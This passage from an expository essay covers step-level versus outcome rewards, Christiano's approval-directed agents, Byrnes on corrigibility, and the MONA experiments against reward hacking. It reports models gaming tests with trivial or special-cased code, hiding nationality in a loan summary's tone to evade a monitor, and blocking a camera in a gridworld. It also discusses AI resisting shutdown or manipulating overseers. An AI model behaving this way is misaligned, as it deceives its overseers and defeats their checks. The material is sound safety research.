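Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the lock, because "every switch is right" is not a sum of rewards for single switches. We could make it one by adding memory to the state, as Alice did for the friend on the walk. The state would record all the settings so far, and the last switch would get a reward of 1 if the lock opened. But each series of settings would appear very rarely in the data, and C would rise from 2 to 2^H, so their bound would also require exponentially many runs.

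Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning from totals alone can take exponentially more runs than learning from step labels, even when the problem has only two steps and the goal is a sum. Their learner chooses its own actions as it goes, instead of working from a fixed set of runs. With step labels, it finds a nearly optimal policy in about d²/ε² runs, where d is the number of features that determine the reward, but with totals alone the number is exponential in d. The gap grows with d, not with the horizon. A learner that sees only totals faces a search problem already known to be hard, in which most choices earn the same and only those close to a hidden direction earn more.

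A positive result in the same paper shows what makes the two-step problem special. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the learner needs about H³/ε² runs, multiplied by the problem's *coverability* and by a factor that depends on the range of functions it considers. Coverability is the value C would have for the best dataset anyone could collect. The two-step problem offers so many different choices that no dataset covers them all well. With step labels, the learner doesn't need such coverage, because the reward for each step has a simple form that it can exploit, but the sum of the two rewards does not have that form.

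A learner that chooses actions along the way also can't rely on Jia and colleagues' two-stage method. If it first fits rewards to the totals and then explores wherever those rewards look best, it can get stuck in a region where it learns nothing new. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating rewards and long-run values together.

Emadi considers processes in which later steps blur the effects of earlier ones, as when polishing or rework makes good and bad wafers more alike. If a share η of the signal survives each stage, a share η^k survives k stages. We can judge a step's quality from the finished products only if n × Δ² × η^k is at least about 1, where n is the number of products and Δ² the initial strength of the signal. With 10,000 wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, we can look back about 47 stages, so a process with 50 stages needs at least one inspection along the way. A million wafers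 would extend the range only to about 75 stages. Emadi places this setting outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse as the number of stages grows.

This limit matters less if we only want good results from the current policy. When good and bad early steps lead to almost the same results, misjudging an early step has little effect on the outcome. Step labels are more valuable if we care about the step itself, or if a better policy could later build on it.

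### Labels on parts of a run

A trainer can also divide a run into segments and label each one. Someone judging a car journey, for example, might separately rate how the driver crossed a junction, reversed and parked. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares two types of label for m segments of equal length. One is the sum of the rewards in the segment. The other is a thumbs up or down, and the chance of a thumbs up rises with that sum along the S-shaped curve used in the Bradley-Terry model.

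With thumbs up or down, the reward lost during learning contains the factor exp(*Hr*/2*m*), where *H* is the number of steps in a run, *r* is the largest reward a step can have and *m* is the number of labels per run. For 20 steps and *r* = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per run, 148 with two and 12 with four. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. The S-shaped curve is almost flat at its ends. A run worth 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995 per cent of the time and a run worth 9 gets one 99.988 per cent of the time, so telling them apart takes a huge number of labels. It takes far fewer if both runs are cut into ten equal parts, worth 1 and 0.9 each, because the parts get a thumbs up 73 and 71 per cent of the time. Comparisons between whole runs have the same weakness, and Jia and colleagues' bound for them contains a factor that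 grows exponentially with the range of the totals.

When the feedback is a sum of rewards, splitting a run into more segments hardly helps the learner. This is compatible with the factor of H that Ren and Xie found, because Du and colleagues make two assumptions that favour the learner. They assume that a given state and action earn the same reward at every step, so the learner can measure that reward repeatedly within one run. They also assume that the noise is independent from step to step, so much of it averages out in the total.

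### What a step label reports

The comparisons so far treat a step label as the reward for that step, but researchers rarely ask people for a reward. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had people check how language models used tools such as a search engine and a calculator. The annotators marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer". They had to predict where the step would lead, so marking it correct comes close to approving of the action.

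Other projects label each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. Automatic methods often restart the model from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step isn't necessarily correct just because the model can still reach the right answer from it. The model may correct a false step later, and it may also fail to reach the right answer from a valid one.

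These labels can differ widely. Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home on a cloudy morning and the day stays dry. The reward is 1, the highest possible, but someone judging the decision would mark it down because there was a 60 per cent chance of rain.

#### Action values and advantages

The *action value* of a step is the total reward we can expect from taking that action and then following a given policy. The *advantage* is the action value minus the average total reward the policy achieves from the same state. The first section measured the advantage against the best policy, but any policy can be used. Within one state, action values and advantages rank the actions in the same order, but they can lead to different policies when a program treats them as rewards and adds them up over a run.

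Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem. In concrete terms, suppose a program first chooses method B or method C, then finishes the work well or badly. Method B earns 1 if the work is finished well and 0 if it is finished badly. Method C earns 2/3 if the work is finished well and 1/2 if it is finished badly. The current policy chooses B and finishes everything badly, so the action value is 0 for choosing B and 1/2 for choosing C.

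| Plan | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, finished well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A program that maximises the sum of action values picks C and loses 1/3. The sum counts much of C's reward twice, once as a forecast when the program chooses C and again when the reward arrives. Advantages avoid this because each one subtracts the value already forecast at the previous step. Over a run, they add up on average to the new policy's value minus the old policy's value. The old policy's value is fixed, so the advantages rank all policies correctly. This is potential shaping again, with the old policy's values as the potential, and it works even if the old policy is bad.

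Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using action values as step rewards for language models can produce the wrong policy. But using advantages instead doesn't remove the need to plan. A program that took the action with the highest advantage at each step would choose C, with an advantage of 1/2, over B, with an advantage of 0. If we measure advantages against the best policy instead, B scores 0 and C scores −1/3, and taking the highest at each step gives the right plan.

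#### Comparing clips by regret

People who compare two short clips of behaviour may also be judging the decisions made in them. The usual algorithms model people as adding up the rewards within each clip. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues consider a model in which people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning that its actions are closer in value to the best ones available.

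Suppose the walker takes the umbrella under cloud in the first clip, and leaves it but stays dry in the second. The rewards are 0.8 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 45 per cent of people will prefer the first clip. The regrets are 0 and 0.4, and the same formula predicts 60 per cent when it uses regrets instead of rewards.

If people compare clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards, the scores it learns are advantages measured against the best policy. Using these scores as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, as explained in the first section, but the algorithm then does planning it could have skipped.

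If all the clips have the same length, adding a fixed amount to the score of every step doesn't change any comparison, so the algorithm can't learn that amount. True advantages of this kind are never above zero. If the learned ones are all 0.1 too high, a program that treats them as rewards can gain 0.1 for every extra step by putting off the end of its task, and may never finish. Knox and colleagues find that mistaking advantage for reward does little harm once this problem is solved. Their conclusion applies to a fixed environment, and if the environment changes, advantages can mislead a program, as the walker's stored numbers did in the drier town.

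### Experiments with both kinds of label

Nath and colleagues trained some reward models on step labels and others on result labels, then had each rank a language model's attempts at tasks that required several tools. Their benchmark contains 485 tasks. The models trained on step labels ranked a correct attempt first more often, by 19 per cent for attempts from a base model and 11 per cent for attempts from a fine-tuned one.

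People labelled the steps in the benchmark, but a strong language model labelled the steps in the training data. Each step label in the training data therefore passed on some of that model's judgement, and a single label on the result could pass on much less. The experiment shows that step labels were useful, but it doesn't show that result labels contain too little information. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come mostly from the algorithms that use the result labels.

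Fan and colleagues published an experiment in September 2026 that supports that suspicion. They trained language models to check solutions to mathematics problems. The model first writes out its reasoning, then labels each step as right or wrong, and finally judges the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever labels it gave the steps. Checking the steps can still help it reach the correct verdict. In one example, the problem asks for zero raised to a very large power, and the solution answers 1 by applying the rule that a positive number raised to the power zero is 1. A model that detects that the solution has swapped the base and the exponent will also detect that the answer is wrong.

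The researchers tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first faulty step or recognise that there is none. They also trained one of the models with AutoPSV, an older method that learns step scores from result labels without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, new method | 3,200 results | 85.2 |
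| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, new method | 3,200 results | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoPSV | 3,200 results | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoPSV | 197,000 results | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human labels on steps | 56.5 |

The comparison with AutoPSV is the most informative, because both methods started from the same model and used the same kind of label. The new method did far better with about a sixtieth of the data. The last row doesn't prove that result labels are better than human step labels, since that model came from an older family and wasn't trained to write out its reasoning before judging.

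Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with a bound from information theory. The information that the written reasoning contains about the steps is at least

(uncertainty about the result before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the result once the steps are known).

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model's verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the result, the third is zero. The reasoning must therefore contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, because the result is only right or wrong. Finding the first faulty step among ten, or establishing that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. So the theorem explains why the training favours some attention to the steps, but not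 why the models got so good at locating mistakes.

The models probably had most of that skill before this training. Jia and colleagues' regression starts with a list of possible reward functions and chooses among them using only the totals. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, could already check many steps, and training on the result labels rewarded it for doing so carefully. That may be why 3,200 labels were enough in a setting where the general bounds guarantee very little.

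The bound also suggests that the method should work less well when a model can guess the result without checking the steps, which makes the first term small, or when the steps only loosely determine the result, which makes the third large. The gains were in fact smaller on tasks in which models search for information or use tools over several turns. Qwen3-4B-Thinking found the first mistake in 49.1 per cent of cases, up from 43.7 per cent. The larger Qwen3-8B-Thinking gained 17.2 points on one set of these tasks but lost 3.2 on another.

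## Approving actions instead of specifying outcomes

*ToolComp*'s annotators had to foresee where a step would lead before they could call it reasonable. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building a whole agent around judgements of this kind. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its human *overseer*, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody writes down a utility for any outcome. Christiano calls such an agent *approval-directed*. A *goal-directed* agent instead has a utility function over outcomes and looks for the actions that lead to the best ones.

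On a cloudy morning, a machine built this way to advise the walker would predict whether the walker, after thinking about the forecast and the nuisance of carrying things, would approve of taking the umbrella. It wouldn't store 0.8 as the value of a dry walk with an umbrella.

Christiano later grouped this design with two others as *act-based agents*: one that takes the action the user would tell it to take, and one that works out what the user would currently prefer it to do. All three serve people's short-term preferences about the next action. He admits that it's hard to say where preferences about an action end. For example, a chess player can prefer to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, or to have the fulfilling life that winning might help bring about.

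### Why actions might be easier to judge

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares maximising approval with maximising a utility function. Judging how good a possible future is might require people to evaluate billions of years of history in societies as strange to them as theirs would be to the first farmers. But they need to know only what the AI knows to rate its actions well enough to guide it. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the AI's evidence favours the first box. An overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will approve of opening the first box. That approval is enough to guide the AI, so the overseer doesn't have to find out where the diamond is.

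People can rate an agent's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and engineers can use the ratings as ordinary training data. A designer who writes down a goal may have to decide how the agent should reason about cases like Newcomb's problem, or about tiny chances of enormous benefits. Christiano thinks an approval-directed agent can leave these questions open, because it won't follow a theory to a conclusion that its overseer would plainly reject.

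Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and someone will probably notice. But an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Suppose an AI is told to switch itself off, but calculates that it could do more good by staying on. A goal-directed AI may have a reason to refuse, while an approval-directed one will switch off if its overseer would rate that action highest. Even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano thinks many imperfect models would lead an agent to ask its user what to do without manipulating the answer, and that the user could then correct the remaining errors.

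The drawback is that Arthur acts well only as far as both Arthur and Hugh can recognise a good action. In chess, Arthur will make the moves that Hugh considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano proposes improving the overseer along with the agent. Hugh can consult AI assistants, delegate to people he trusts, and take days to assess a decision that Arthur made in seconds. But the agent's safety depends on Hugh keeping up with Arthur, and if he can't, Arthur's extra ability goes unused.

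### Outcomes return through the rating

Christiano tells Hugh to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. An obvious objection is that this only moves the preferences over outcomes into Hugh's head.

One of Christiano's examples shows that ratings of actions have to reflect how much worse one result is than another, just as the decision about the umbrella did. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, compared with still 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur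 takes the detour.

Approval still shifts the conversion to Hugh, who combines his own values and beliefs only for the actions Arthur is considering. Engineers therefore don't have to infer his utilities from behaviour that many different utilities could explain. But his ratings depend on his beliefs as well as his values, so a machine that merely stored such ratings would go wrong in the drier town, as the walker's stored rewards did. The machine must instead predict what the walker would say about the new climate, or ask again.

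Another version of the objection is that Arthur may pursue goals internally, for example by choosing calculations that help to predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggests that Hugh's approval could guide those internal choices too, down to the level where the program executes its next instruction. He accepts that someone still has to define "Hugh" and "considered at length", and to build a program that reliably finds highly rated actions. Critics think these tasks are the real difficulty and that approval only hides it. He replies that a goal-directed design has equally serious versions of these problems, and that a better theory of rational choice would do little to solve them.

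### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

If Arthur considers enough possible actions, it may find one that Hugh rates highly only because the description misleads him. Christiano agrees that this is a serious problem when the system learns from real ratings, because the system can then get higher ratings by proposing actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person looks at them. He reports that some researchers consider this fatal to the idea. He hopes the overseer, with enough help, will be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions.

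Hugh is safer from gradual manipulation because Arthur picks the action with the highest predicted rating now and doesn't add up future ratings. Arthur therefore gains nothing by flattering Hugh to get higher ratings later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that rough models of people are safe. As Christiano reports the objection, a program might learn that people approve of whatever maximises their expected utility, but have a slightly wrong model of that utility, and so predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replies that any human would find this prediction absurd, so the question is how hard it would be for a program to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

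The researcher Ryan Carey pointed out that this depends on how the program chooses. If it samples from actions people normally take, small errors in its model probably do little harm. If it searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find the rare cases where the model is most wrong. The earlier experiment, in which a language model learned to exploit a judge of its stories, supports Carey's point. However, the result was only mediocre stories, which is the kind of failure Christiano expects.

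### Preferences about more than the final state

Christiano's agent accepts being switched off because its overseer approves. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes asks what kind of preferences an AI would need in order to accept correction for its own reasons. He separates preferences over *future states* from all other preferences. Preferences over future states depend only on the state of the world after a course of action, typically long after, while other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way.

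He takes his first example from Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and keeps doing this. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. But if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, they are spending it on something they want. Once preferences can cover whole histories, any behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences, as with the utility function that fits everything.

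Byrnes calls an AI *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch when it breaks, and neither presses the switch itself nor persuades anyone else to. He doubts that preferences over future states alone can produce this behaviour. An AI that prefers humans to *end up* in control could take power from them now and return it much later. A preference for humans to *remain* in control would rule this out, but it concerns the whole period, not just the final state.

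Byrnes sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits "there will be lots of paperclips" and one for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then picks a plan that does well on both. He keeps the preference about the future number of paperclips because he thinks an AI without long-term aims would be too weak to do original research or invent important technologies. The AI would normally reject a plan to remove its own concern for human control, because that plan would get a low second score. Byrnes considers it an open question whether an AI could learn the concept of human control well enough to apply it in strange situations.

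One commenter replied that earlier formal work hadn't been limited to preferences over future states. A paper on making an AI indifferent to being switched off defined reward on histories. Another, on corrigibility, defined utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of its three-step problem. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read the first paper and corrected his post. He still thought that in their informal arguments, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expected powerful AI to care only about the distant future. The correction weakens his diagnosis, because researchers who already allowed preferences over histories had still found corrigibility hard to specify.

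Another commenter argued that the distinction is unstable because future states contain records of the past, so an AI could rank final states by a logbook's account of how they came about. Byrnes answered that the AI will forge the logbook if it can, and that otherwise the logbook is just a way of giving it preferences over histories.

Another objection concerns what people mean by being *able* to switch an AI off. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which it shuts down if someone presses the switch, and likes best those in which nobody presses it. It then has a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. People want it to be true that the AI *would* shut down if they tried to make it, even if they never try. Whether this is true depends on what could have happened, as with Skalse and Abate's modal tasks.

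Critics also asked how to combine the two scores. If human control counts for too little, the AI may find plans that gradually erode it, and if it counts for too much, the AI may do nothing useful. Byrnes replied that he was answering the claim that no such design could work, not offering a finished one. In a later comment he was somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

### Training one step at a time

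In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take a single action, while others need several steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as covering a camera and then breaking a rule in front of it.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds in. It adjusts each action to increase only

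(reward for this step) + (overseer's approval of this step).

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from their results.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. This result makes Christiano's position on manipulation precise. The agent gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer next week, but it can still gain by making today's action look better than it is.

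They also prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value that the best policy would go on to achieve. If the approval is instead based on an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert but can still fall short of the best result. For example, in the earlier choice between methods B and C, an agent guided by the old policy's values does better than that policy but still picks C and misses the best plan.

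#### Three environments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended mainly on how many tests it passed. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

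Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the code's reward when adjusting how the model wrote tests. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training had taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten repetitions, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA's code did better on valid tests that the researchers had held back. Labels on each step therefore weren't enough to prevent the hack when the final reward could still influence the first step.

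In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it based only on the summary. The researchers invented data in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

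Ordinary training brought the score close to 1 with hardly any penalties. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than a Welsh applicant's when their applications differed only in nationality. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

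The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally *rewarded* mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still produced a model that hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, although the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. An agent that looked one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. At moderate levels of error, it could still look far enough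 ahead to do the task well without learning to block the camera.

Gemini's tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments so that hacks would be easy to produce and recognise. The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes this incentive, but weaker evidence that approval can guide an agent through a long, realistic task.

#### Forecasts and results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the forecast with a real result. They gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the outcome of that decision as the approval for the summary. The hack returned, because the trained model learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

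This gives a more exact answer to the objection that outcomes return through the rating. An overseer can think about outcomes without reintroducing the hack, as long as the approval reflects what the overseer expects and understands. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, the safest of which is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole run and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Relying on a better forecaster is also risky. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve a trick without having seen it.

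#### The price of a cautious overseer

MONA usually earns less of the measured reward, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. In the loan example, the behaviour the designers wanted earned the lower score. When the reward is accurate, though, a lower score means worse performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because an overseer would have rated it badly. Christiano accepted the same limit for Arthur. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and intended it for later ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

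MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In some runs the model wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, until a penalty for long programs removed the incentive. In a shorter account of the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful. A reader asked whether an agent trained to operate a computer would learn to impress its judges. Shah replied that an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the wrong link while the agent was booking a restaurant, but would then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. That seems plausible for an agent weaker than its overseer, but MONA wasn't meant for such agents.

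The Camera Dropbox agent's approval signal was computed from a policy that already did the task correctly, which no real overseer could supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this signal with one learned from examples. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

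| Training | Runs with a hack | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, and the third from Heath's own experiments. Heath trained the agent in the third row for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes its task has little opportunity to cheat, so this one may have avoided hacks only because it had learned very little. With longer training, it might become more useful, or it might learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.
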